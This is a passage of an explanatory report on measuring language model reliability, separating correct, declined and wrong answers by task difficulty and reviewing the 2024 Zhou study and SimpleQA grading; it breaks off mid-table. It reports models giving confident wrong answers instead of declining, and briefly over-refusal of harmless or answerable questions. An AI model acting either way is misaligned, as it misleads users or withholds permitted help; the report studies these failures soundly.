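# Measuring language model reliability across task difficulty, with avoided and wrong answers counted separately

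## What a single accuracy score leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. People use these models as general assistants for tasks such as answering factual questions, doing sums and writing code. To compare models, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They usually report an accuracy score, which is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

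A model with 60% accuracy may have answered the other 40% of questions wrongly, or it may mostly have replied that it did not know. The score does not distinguish between these cases. It also does not show whether the failures were on questions that most people find hard or on ones that look trivial. Someone deciding when to trust the model would want to know both. The first step is to count wrong answers and declined questions separately at each level of difficulty.

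### How a benchmark produces the score

One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from the AI company OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One person wrote each question and a reference answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (answer: Michio Sugeno). A second person answered the question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. To test a model, a researcher sends it every question, and another language model grades the replies. The grader marks a reply "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by 4,326. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are flawed, so even a model that knew everything would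 probably score slightly below 100%.

SimpleQA is unusual in marking "incorrect" and "not attempted" separately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four older benchmarks for the same reason: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (sentence completion), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). On all four, a declined question scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, which encourages models to guess.

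### Three outcomes and the ratios built on them

The remedy is to count correct, avoidant and incorrect responses separately, as Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) do in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. An avoidant response gives no answer to the question. It may be a statement such as "I don't know", a refusal on safety grounds, or text that nobody could read as an answer. If c, a and i are the shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect responses, then c + a + i = 1.

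The table shows several ratios calculated from these shares for two 2025 OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini's responses were 16.0% correct, 63.2% avoidant and 20.8% incorrect. o4-mini's were 20.6% correct, 2.6% avoidant and 76.8% incorrect.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | share of all questions answered correctly | 16.0% | 20.6% |
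| Prudence | c + a | share of responses that are not wrong answers | 79.2% | 23.2% |
| Ultracrepidarianism | i / (a + i) | share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Coverage | c + i | share of questions the model answers | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective accuracy | c / (c + i) | accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer | 43.5% | 21.1% |

Zhou and colleagues use "ultracrepidarian", an old word for a person who gives opinions on subjects they know too little about, to describe models that answer a question when they don't know the answer. Wei and colleagues call selective accuracy "correct given attempted".

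On SimpleQA, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about four in five wrong, and GPT-5-mini somewhat more than half. Both error rates are high, but SimpleQA is hard by design, since it includes only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had got wrong.

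The shares of correct, avoided and wrong answers add up to 1, so accuracy and either coverage or prudence are enough to calculate all three shares and everything else in the table.

None of the replacement metrics is enough alone, either. A model that declines every question has a prudence of 100% but is useless. A model can also raise its selective accuracy by answering only the questions it is surest of. For example, of the eight models compared in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, OpenAI's Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, with a median of 0.541 over three trials. But it declined 63.0% of the questions that had a valid option.

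### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three invented models each answer 300 questions, of which people find 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard. Each cell gives the number of correct, avoidant and incorrect responses, in that order.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 / 1 / 1 | 62 / 30 / 8 | 20 / 74 / 6 | 180 / 105 / 15 |
| Model B | 85 / 0 / 15 | 60 / 0 / 40 | 35 / 0 / 65 | 180 / 0 / 120 |
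| Model C | 80 / 5 / 15 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 180 / 105 / 15 |

All three have an accuracy of 60%. On a leaderboard they would tie.

Counting avoided and wrong answers separately is enough to distinguish Model B. It never declines to answer, so all 120 of its failures are wrong answers. Wrong answers make up 40% of its responses, compared with 5% of Model A's. Its selective accuracy is 60%, compared with 92.3% for Model A.

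Models A and C, however, still look identical. Both have 60% correct, 35% avoidant and 5% incorrect responses, so every ratio in the earlier table is the same for both: prudence 95%, coverage 65%, selective accuracy 92.3% and ultracrepidarianism 12.5%. They differ in where their 15 wrong answers fall. Model A gives one on an easy question and 14 on medium and hard ones, while Model C gives all 15 on easy questions. Model C is therefore wrong on as many easy questions as the reckless Model B, and a user who asks only easy questions benefits little from its caution on harder ones.

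How much this matters depends on what people ask. If a user's questions are 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the share of wrong answers they receive is the average of a model's error rates at the three levels, weighted by those percentages. For Model A that is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.05 × 6% = 2.3%. For Model C it is 0.80 × 15% = 12%, and for Model B it is a little over 21%. On the benchmark, where each level makes up a third of the questions, A and C both had an error rate of 5%.

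Model C is better for a user who asks only hard questions, giving 40 correct answers and no wrong ones, compared with 20 correct and 6 wrong from Model A. If medium and hard questions are equally common in the mix, the two models give the same share of wrong answers when exactly a third of the questions are easy. Model A gives a smaller share when more than a third are easy, and Model C does when less than a third are. The breakdown by difficulty therefore lets users work out which model is better for the questions they ask, which they can't do from the totals alone.

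### What "reliability" means

People use "reliability" for several different properties of AI systems. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use the engineering definition, under which a system is reliable if it performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. A claim of reliability then needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions (the "operating envelope") and documented evidence. Pan and colleagues regard average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and either abstains or passes the matter to a human.

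This report uses a narrower definition for question answering, in which a model is reliable to the extent that its wrong answers are rare or occur where a user can expect them. In engineering terms, a wrong answer is a failure, and a range of difficulty corresponds to the operating envelope. The part about users' expectations comes from Zhou and colleagues, who say errors should form "a predictable pattern that humans can understand". In their example, early language models failed so regularly at sums like 20 + 183 that nobody used them as calculators, so the failures did little harm. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which led people to rely on them, but they could still fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

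This is a different matter from getting the same result on repeated runs. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with the help of software tools. They run each of T tasks several times, take the success rate p of each task, and compute an "outcome consistency":

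C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the sum if the model always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the model succeeds half the time. A model with 60% accuracy over ten tasks has a consistency of 1 if it always succeeds at six of them and always fails at the other four. If it instead succeeds 60% of the time at every task, each term is 0.2 squared and its consistency is 0.04. Consistency is worth measuring because accuracy is the same in both cases. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has a consistency of 1. Models A, B and C would therefore have equal consistency if each repeated its answers word for word on every run.

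Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are robustness to changed conditions, safety (limits on how bad a failure can be) and predictability. Predictability seems close to the meaning of reliability used here, but they measure it by comparing an agent's stated confidence with how often it succeeds. A user who is still deciding whether to ask a question can judge only from the question, because the agent hasn't stated any confidence yet.

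Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They call a model reliable on a category of tasks if it always, or nearly always, answers clear questions in that category correctly. They then look for the model's "reliability frontier", the most advanced tasks that it performs consistently without error. Under that definition, a declined question counts against the model. This seems right for easy questions, where there is little excuse for declining, but rather harsh for hard ones, where declining may be the best response.

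### The argument, and which parts need evidence

The argument against relying on accuracy alone is that it doesn't show users which questions they can safely hand over to a model. Users decide what to hand over by how hard it looks to them, but accuracy averages over every level of difficulty. It also scores both declined questions and wrong answers as zero, although they have different consequences for the user.

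The three invented models are enough to prove that accuracy averages in this way, because the point is arithmetic. The claims about costs and users are open to doubt.

Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published specification for its models, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking seems sensible for most purposes, but it doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than another. Kalai and colleagues stress that this varies with the context, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. It also varies with how easily the user can check the answer. A user can quickly check whether the solution to an anagram is a word made of the right letters, so a wrong solution wastes a few seconds and is hardly worse than "I don't know". A wrong date in a legal filing may go unnoticed until it does damage.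 Whether wrong answers are much worse than declined questions therefore depends in part on whether people catch them, which only experiments with people can settle.

The claim about what users hand over has a formal version in Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise. A benchmark computes

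Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x)),

where p(x) is a fixed set of weights on the questions. A person who uses the model experiences

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the mix of questions that this person chooses to give to this particular model. The mix depends on the model because people form a view of what the model can do and choose accordingly.

A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still give its users more wrong answers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model cannot score lower on any benchmark. Users of the first soon learn its limits, give it only arithmetic and see no errors. Users of the second see it do advanced calculus, reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it single-variable problems that it gets wrong. If the three kinds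 of problem are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong. Model C has a milder form of the same defect, because its faultless record on hard questions would lead most people to trust it on easy ones.

This is mathematically possible, but whether it happens depends on how people choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues surveyed people about how one answer from a model changed their expectations of another. The survey measured beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence of what people delegate. People may instead do the easy things themselves and turn to a model only when they are stuck. Their questions would then be mostly hard, and Model C would serve them better than Model A. The argument also depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that people roughly agree about which questions are hard, and that this judgement affects what they ask or how closely they check the reply.

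Real models might not differ in the way that Models A, B and C do. Accuracy would still be a useful guide if more accurate models also made fewer errors and made them in the expected places. The SimpleQA figures already count against the first condition, since o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave far more wrong answers.

Vendrow and colleagues offer some evidence of errors in unexpected places. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks that the field had largely stopped using, because the best models scored around 90 to 95% and researchers blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions. They corrected or removed the faulty questions they could find, so that a perfect score was possible. Faulty questions did explain more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks, but no tested model got everything right on most of these simple tasks. For example, one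 sentence said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink, and most of the models answered that "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee.

These models were available in January 2025, and newer ones may well pass, but researchers had considered the scores close to perfect and had not noticed the errors.

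## The 2024 study of 32 models

The practice of counting correct, avoidant and incorrect responses at each level of difficulty comes from Zhou and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de València and the University of Cambridge, who published their study in *Nature* in September 2024. They wanted to know whether language models had become more reliable for users as developers improved them. They concluded that, up to 2023, the mismatch between the tasks that are hard for models and those that are hard for people had not diminished. Some people had expected that it would. The Valencia university's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2022 that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish".

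### Models, questions and prompts

Developers had improved their models in two ways. They "scaled up" the models by giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training text and more computation. They also "shaped up" the models after pretraining, the initial training in which a model learns to continue a text. For example, they taught models to follow instructions, adjusted them to people's ratings of their answers, or filtered their output for safety. Zhou and colleagues call a model "raw" if it has had only pretraining.

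The study covers 17 raw and 15 shaped-up models from three families. Ten are OpenAI GPT models: four raw GPT-3 models from 2020, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and six shaped-up successors, the last two of which are versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Another ten are LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023, seven raw and three chat versions. The remaining twelve are BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Six of these are raw, and the other six, called BLOOMz, are shaped-up.

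The team tested every model on five sets of questions. The number after each example is its human difficulty, roughly the percentage of average people whom survey participants expected to fail it.

| Benchmark | Items | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagram | 1,570 | unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | "efe" (18) |
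| Locality | 2,341 | name the largest city within some distance of a given city | less than 98 km from Altea (93) |
| Science | 1,544 | choose one of several answers | what shining a light through a diamond can do (37) |
| Transforms | 730 | extract, edit or reformat information | find the domain of an email address (39) |

The science questions include 1,000 from OpenBookQA, which covers basic science, and 544 from GPQA, whose graduate-level questions are hard to answer even with a search engine. The transforms cover 73 kinds of office task, with ten items each.

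People word the same request differently, so the team compiled 15 prompts for each benchmark, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet, and tested the models on every item in all 15 wordings. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero so that differences between answers would come from the wording rather than from chance. The models gave about 4.2 million responses, too many to read, so the team used pattern-matching rules to sort them into correct, avoidant and incorrect. They then ranked each benchmark's items from easiest to hardest, divided them into 30 bins of equal size, and calculated the share of each outcome in each bin.

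### What changed between generations

Accuracy rose in all three families as the models grew and received further training. Every model did worse on questions that people find harder, and the correlation between human difficulty and correct answers was high in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. A person's sense of how hard a question is therefore helps predict whether a model will get it right.

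Users could rarely identify a range of questions on which a model hardly ever failed. The exception was GPT-4 on science, where its results were almost perfect from low to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. Yael Moros-Daval, one of the study's authors, said in the press release that there was no "safe zone" in which users could trust a model to work perfectly. Few tools of any kind work perfectly, but the LLaMA models fell short of any standard a user might reasonably set. None reached 60% correct even at the easiest level, after the team adjusted the science scores for random guessing.

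In the GPT family, avoidance fell drastically between ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and text-davinci-003, a shaped-up model from 2022, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. José Hernández-Orallo, another co-author, told *Nature* that the models now answer almost everything, "and that means more correct, but also more incorrect," as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*.

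Ideally, a model would decline more often on harder questions, where it is more often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs of this in a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first, then levelled off as the questions got harder still. The share of avoidant responses rarely grew faster than the share of wrong ones. Users therefore had no range of hard questions that they could count on a model to decline, and mostly no range of easy ones that they could count on it to answer correctly.

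The team also checked whether a few bad prompts were lowering the results. The raw GPT models and all the LLaMA models were very sensitive to wording, even on a task as unambiguous as addition, and could solve some easy items only with certain prompts. The shaped-up GPT models were much steadier, although their results still varied with the wording at some levels of difficulty. Some prompts that worked better than average on hard items worked worse on easy ones, so someone who chose a wording by testing it on difficult problems could end up with more wrong answers on simple ones.

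### Separating scale from further training

The GPT results cannot show which kind of improvement reduced avoidance, because GPT-4 differs from the raw GPT-3 models in its further training and presumably also in its size and training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Nine pairs of models get round this problem. Meta released three of its LLaMA-2 models, and BigScience all six sizes of BLOOM, in both a raw and a shaped-up version with the same pretraining. If the shaped-up version declines less often than its raw twin, size cannot be the reason. The extra computation is also tiny. Training the largest BLOOM model took 5.77 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training its shaped-up twin took 5.91 × 10²³, or about 2% more. (That particular pair is not perfectly matched, because the team had to compress the shaped-up model to fit it on their machines.)

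To isolate the effect of scale, the team compared models of different sizes within each group. They added the other raw models whose training computation was known, for a total of 17 raw and 9 shaped-up models, and plotted the shares of avoidant and incorrect responses against training computation. For the raw models, this varied more than a thousandfold, from 6.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.1 × 10²³ operations.

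The shaped-up models, which had received further training, avoided far fewer questions than the raw ones and gave far more wrong answers. Larger raw models gave considerably more wrong answers than smaller ones, but also more correct ones. Both shares could rise because the larger models avoided fewer questions. Ultracrepidarianism, the share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct, also rose with scale.

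This comparison is the study's best evidence about causes, but it does not show which part of the further training matters. BigScience trained BLOOMz on a large mixture of tasks with example answers and did nothing specific about safety. Meta trained the LLaMA-2 chat models on human feedback and examples of safe behaviour. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers' aims had a lot to do with the result. Further training had usually penalized answers that hedge or look uncertain, and some developers had set out to build models that are "never evasive". Developers with different aims might get models that decline to answer more often.

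*Know2Guess* (2026) supports that reading. The benchmark mixes questions a model should answer with questions it should decline, and it covers several newer open models that have had further training. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B scored 0.94 out of 1 for abstaining where it should and declined only 3.6% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3-8B had a perfect score for abstaining but declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. The FLAN models, an older family that Google trained on example answers to many tasks, much as BigScience trained BLOOMz, almost never abstained. Further training can therefore leave a model too cautious, not cautious enough, or about right.

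Some newer models still answer nearly every question. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of knowledge and reasoning about Islamic law, the leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstained on fewer than 4% of queries, although only 65 to 68% of their answers were correct. Some of the remainder were partly right, and fewer than 15% were plainly wrong.

Abstention can also be added afterwards. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes work in progress that estimates a model's confidence in each answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the confidence is too low. Moros-Daval has tried this on a LLaMA model doing arithmetic, with several cut-offs.

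### Does unreadable output count as caution?

The study's way of counting avoidance weakens its comparison of raw and shaped-up models. A raw model continues text, so when given an anagram to solve, it may produce another anagram, part of a web page, or nonsense. Zhou and colleagues report that the raw models' avoidance tended to consist of this kind of non-conforming output, which nobody could interpret as an answer. Counting it as avoidance raises a model's prudence, the share of responses that are not wrong answers, so a model that produced only nonsense would score close to the maximum.

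Counting gibberish as avoidance can change which model appears more prudent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a raw model gives 10 correct answers, 30 wrong answers and 60 pieces of gibberish to 100 questions, and never says that it doesn't know. Its shaped-up version gives 50 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, and says "I don't know" 5 times. With gibberish counted as avoidance, prudence is 70% for the raw model and 55% for the shaped-up one. If the gibberish is left out, only 10 of the raw model's 40 remaining responses are correct, so its prudence is 25%.

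Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, give a more general reason for doubt. They discuss testing raw models on reasoning, but their argument applies to any test that marks such models' output right or wrong. Pretraining optimizes a model to produce likely text, which is not always correct. A textbook, for example, may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a raw model that sees a question followed by the word "Answer" may do the same. Chan and colleagues compare the practice to training a program to tell benign tumours from malignant ones and then grading it on whether it can guess the patient's sex. If they are right, it is not really accurate to treat a raw model's wrong answers as failed attempts or its gibberish as a decision to hold back.

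Zhou and colleagues also analysed the types of avoidance. They found that in the shaped-up models, a smaller share of avoidance was non-conforming output and a larger share was epistemic, meaning the model said it did not know or could not answer. They call this trend positive, but add that it was not consistent and could not compensate for the overall drop in avoidance.

That reply works if the concern is the effect on users. Gibberish misleads nobody, but a plausible wrong answer may, and the shaped-up models gave more of those per hundred questions, however one classifies the rest. The reply does not show that the models became less cautious. If most of the raw models' avoidance was gibberish, they had little caution to lose, and models that sometimes say "I don't know" are an improvement in that respect.

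The change from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 is better evidence of a real decline in avoidance, since both models follow instructions and seldom produce gibberish. But avoidance had risen only slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo before it fell in GPT-4. The drop from the first GPT-3 models was much larger and accounts for most of the overall decline.

### Whether the models became "less reliable"

The paper's title states that larger and more instructable models "become less reliable". The abstract softens this to "may have become", while the university's press release used a stronger phrase than either, "increasingly unreliable".

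Zhou and colleagues summarize reliability with six indicators. They measure three things for correct responses and again for prudent responses: their share, how stable they are when the prompt changes, and how closely they follow human difficulty. The table compares the shaped-up models with the raw ones.

| | Correct responses | Prudent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all responses | higher | lower |
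| Stability across prompts | higher | higher |
| Concordance with human difficulty | lower | little different |

Three of the six indicators improved, two got worse and one barely moved. The title is true if prudence and concordance matter more than accuracy and stability, which is a defensible view because users can plan around failures they can foresee. But the early models, which nobody relied on for arithmetic, were predictable partly because they were bad. Some loss of predictability seems hard to avoid when models go from failing at almost every task to succeeding at many.

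The title also looks different if we count only the questions that a model answers. In the invented example, the raw model got 10 of its 40 answers right, or 25%, and the shaped-up model got 50 of its 95 right, or about 53%. A user who ignores gibberish would call the shaped-up model more reliable, even though it gave 45 wrong answers and the raw model gave 30.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites the study to argue that whether avoidance is acceptable depends on what the service has to do. Neither the accuracy score nor the six indicators can determine whether it is acceptable for a particular service.

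The title's claim about size needs a further qualification, because the results for shaped-up models, which are the ones most people use, are closer to "no more reliable" than to "less reliable". Among the raw models, larger ones gave more wrong answers. Among the shaped-up models, wrong answers did not decrease with scale, even though correct answers increased. In each family, the most powerful shaped-up model had the highest accuracy and the greatest stability, but it matched or did worse than some of the others on every other measure.

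### How far the findings reach

Some of the "easy" questions were not very easy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty ratings come out high on some benchmarks because the participants who gave them were mostly not experts. On the locality benchmark, where questions about better-known cities count as easier, even a question about the surroundings of Toronto has a difficulty of 92, so errors at the low end of that benchmark are probably not on questions that people find easy.

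The addition benchmark has too few short sums to fill its easiest bin. The team chose the length of each number at random between 1 and 100 digits, so short sums like 3913 + 92, in which neither number has more than four digits, should make up only about 8 of the 5,000 sums they started with (5,000 × 0.04²). Each of the 30 bins holds about 105 sums, so even the easiest must consist mainly of longer ones. The anagrams give better evidence about easy questions. The team took up to 100 words of each length, which is enough three-letter words to fill the easiest bin, and the GPT models still made errors at that end of the scale.

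The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the drop in avoidance. One published example from the science benchmark includes the instruction "you need to provide the correct option", and examples from the transforms benchmark forbid any output except the requested result. A model that follows such instructions is unlikely to reply that it doesn't know, whereas a raw model that ignores them may go off topic and have its response counted as avoidance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published examples for addition, anagrams and locality contain no such instruction. Zhou and colleagues also did not know how often real users write prompts like theirs, so the averages over 15 prompts may not match any user's experience.

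Academics at Spanish universities pointed out other limitations of the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of reactions from the day it came out. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia thought the study was very well done, but pointed out that anagrams, sums and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for these tasks. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, so the models were already old when it was published.

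Both of them regretted the absence of o1, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Haya expected the findings to carry over to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were technically similar to their predecessors, but not necessarily to o1. He had tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 got wrong. The authors also say that reasoning models, and models that can use external tools such as a calculator, may behave differently.

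Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the question about newer models with a separate document of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-3.1-405B. It includes pairs in which a model solved a very hard task but failed a much simpler one of the same kind. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". To find examples of models failing to avoid tasks they could not solve, the researchers gave them tasks from the hardest 1% in each domain. The two o1 models often spent 50 to 140 seconds on such a task and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying that they could not solve it.

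The authors rightly call these examples anecdotal. They chose the pairs to show that such failures exist, and mostly used the models' ordinary chat interfaces rather than the study's controlled set-up. The examples do not show how often the failures happen or whether they had become rarer since GPT-4. Haya's test has the same limitation, and its result is compatible with these examples, since a model can improve on most problems and still get "yummy" wrong. The press release left out the qualification and said the researchers had "further found" that these problems persisted in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

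The corrected benchmarks of Vendrow and colleagues provide firmer evidence about easy questions. The models that failed their question about the pen and the coffee included o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. This supports the claim that reasoning models of early 2025 still had no range of easy questions that they answered without error. It doesn't show whether they had learned to decline hard questions, because Vendrow and colleagues did not count declining separately.

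## Sorting responses into correct, avoidant and incorrect

To count declined questions separately from wrong answers, researchers need a rule for telling them apart. "I don't know" and confident mistakes are easy to classify, but models also reply "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney", ask what the question means, or reach their output limit before giving an answer. How researchers classify these replies changes the shares of avoidant and incorrect responses, sometimes enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

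### What counts as avoidant

The table suggests a coding for each common kind of reply to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" (answer: Canberra).

| Kind of reply | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't know." | avoidant |
| Refusal | "I'm not able to discuss political topics." | avoidant |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the capital today or before 1927?" | avoidant |
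| Vague answer | "It's an inland city in the south-east." | avoidant |
| Hedge with the right answer | "I'm not certain, but I think it's Canberra." | correct |
| Hedge with a wrong answer | "I'm not certain, but I think it's Sydney." | incorrect |
| Several candidates | "It's either Canberra or Sydney." | incorrect |
| Non-conforming output | "What is the capital of Austria? What is the capital of Belgium?" | avoidant |
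| Truncated reply | three paragraphs of history that stop before naming a city | avoidant |
| Silence | an empty reply | avoidant |

The table follows the SimpleQA definitions where they apply. Wei and colleagues grade a reply "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, however tentatively, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the whole answer nor contradicts it. Marking replies like "either Canberra or Sydney" as incorrect means a model can't score well by naming every plausible candidate, though it seems rather harsh, since the user does learn something from such a reply.

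Partial answers are the hardest to place. One example question in the SimpleQA grading instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. Answering only "Malia" is incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting to not knowing the other name is "not attempted". For another question, whose answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is "not attempted", so adding "around" turns a wrong answer into an avoidant one.

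*Cortex* (2026), a paper on building information from a prompt into a model's own parameters, also tests models on SimpleQA, but its grading instructions list "incomplete" answers as incorrect. The reply that names only Malia could therefore be graded incorrect there and avoidant under the original instructions. SimpleQA results from different papers can thus rest on slightly different definitions of a wrong answer.

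The *Cortex* instructions also give a single grade to replies that admit ignorance, refuse, or are too vague. That is enough to calculate the three shares, but the subtype is worth recording too. Suppose two models each avoid 20% of questions. One replies "I don't know" to obscure questions, and the other refuses harmless questions about poisons or weapons. They have the same a, but the second model needs a change to its safety training and may be able to answer those questions correctly. A third model with the same a might be producing unreadable text, as the raw models in the 2024 study often did.

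A clarifying question counts as avoidance on SimpleQA because every question is meant to have a single answer. On an ambiguous question, asking for clarification may be the best response. Some benchmarks also include questions with no valid answer, which the model should decline to answer. Both responses still count as avoidant, but researchers should label these questions in advance and report them separately. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a rise in avoidance is an improvement.

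Truncated replies are hard to classify because the researcher's length limit cut them off. A reasoning model may use the whole limit on intermediate steps. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) counts unfinished replies from reasoning models as abstentions. Coding them as avoidant is fair, since the user receives no wrong answer, but "abstention" wrongly suggests that the model declined to answer. It is better to record truncation as its own subtype, then raise the limit to see whether the replies become correct or incorrect.

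Grading one reply then goes as follows:

1. Check that the model produced the reply. If the connection failed, send the question again.
2. Look for an answer. If there is none, code the reply as avoidant and record the subtype.
3. Compare any answer with the reference. Code it as incorrect if it contradicts the reference, correct if it contains the whole reference answer, and avoidant if it does neither.
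4. Note whether the answer came with a hedge, whatever its outcome.
5. When all the replies have a code, check that the three counts add up to the number of questions.

### How miscoded hedges change the results

Hedged wrong answers are easy to miscode. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives plainly wrong answers to 200, says "I don't know" to 150, and gives hedged wrong answers to the remaining 150. A strict grader codes the hedged answers as incorrect, while a lenient grader codes them as avoidant because they contain words like "I'm not certain".

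| Measure | Strict coding | Lenient coding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Avoidant (a) | 15% | 30% |
| Incorrect (i) | 35% | 20% |
| Prudence | 65% | 80% |
| Ultracrepidarianism | 70% | 40% |
| Coverage | 85% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | 58.8% | 71.4% |

Accuracy is 50% in both columns, so a researcher who checks only that the grader reproduces a known accuracy score won't notice that the avoidant and incorrect shares change. A model that never hedges and has 50% correct, 25% avoidant and 25% incorrect responses would have fewer wrong answers than this model under strict coding, but more under lenient coding.

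Miscoding can also create a false pattern across difficulty levels. If a model hedges its wrong answers mainly on hard questions, lenient coding will count those answers as avoidant, and the model's avoidance will appear to rise with difficulty, as it should in a cautious model.

The strict rule seems the better default, because a hedged error still puts a false answer in front of the user, and it is hard to say how strong a hedge would have to be to cancel that out. Most graders of short factual answers use this rule or something close to it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for example, uses a version of the SimpleQA instructions that still marks hedged errors as incorrect. The argument for the lenient view is that a hedge warns the user to check, so someone who reads "I'm not certain, but I think it's Sydney" is better off than someone who reads "Sydney".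 Reporting plain and hedged wrong answers separately (here 20% and 15%) lets readers who prefer the lenient view reclassify the hedged ones.

### Choosing a grader and checking it

The automatic grader that needs the least computation is a text-matching rule, like those Zhou and colleagues used. Moon tested one alongside two language-model graders in a study of small open models answering short factual questions. Moon's rule codes a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains one of ten phrases, such as "I don't know", "not sure", "abstain" or "unknown". It codes any other reply as correct if the reply contains the reference answer or an accepted alternative, and as wrong if not.

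It is easy to find replies that would defeat this rule:

- "The Tomb of the Unknown Soldier" contains the word "unknown", so it counts as an abstention even when it is the right answer.
- "Barack Obama has two children. I'm not sure what they're called" counts as wrong, because the admission comes in the second sentence.
- "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst" counts as correct if one of them is the reference answer.

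Moon's other two graders were Qwen3-30B-A3B, which graded the study's main results, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both received the SimpleQA grading instructions, the question, the reference answer and the reply. To audit all three graders, Moon labelled replies by hand without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. A separate instance of the Claude model served as a second rater. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels on 240 replies chosen at random.

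| Grader | Agreement with the labels | Replies misgraded |
|---|---|---|
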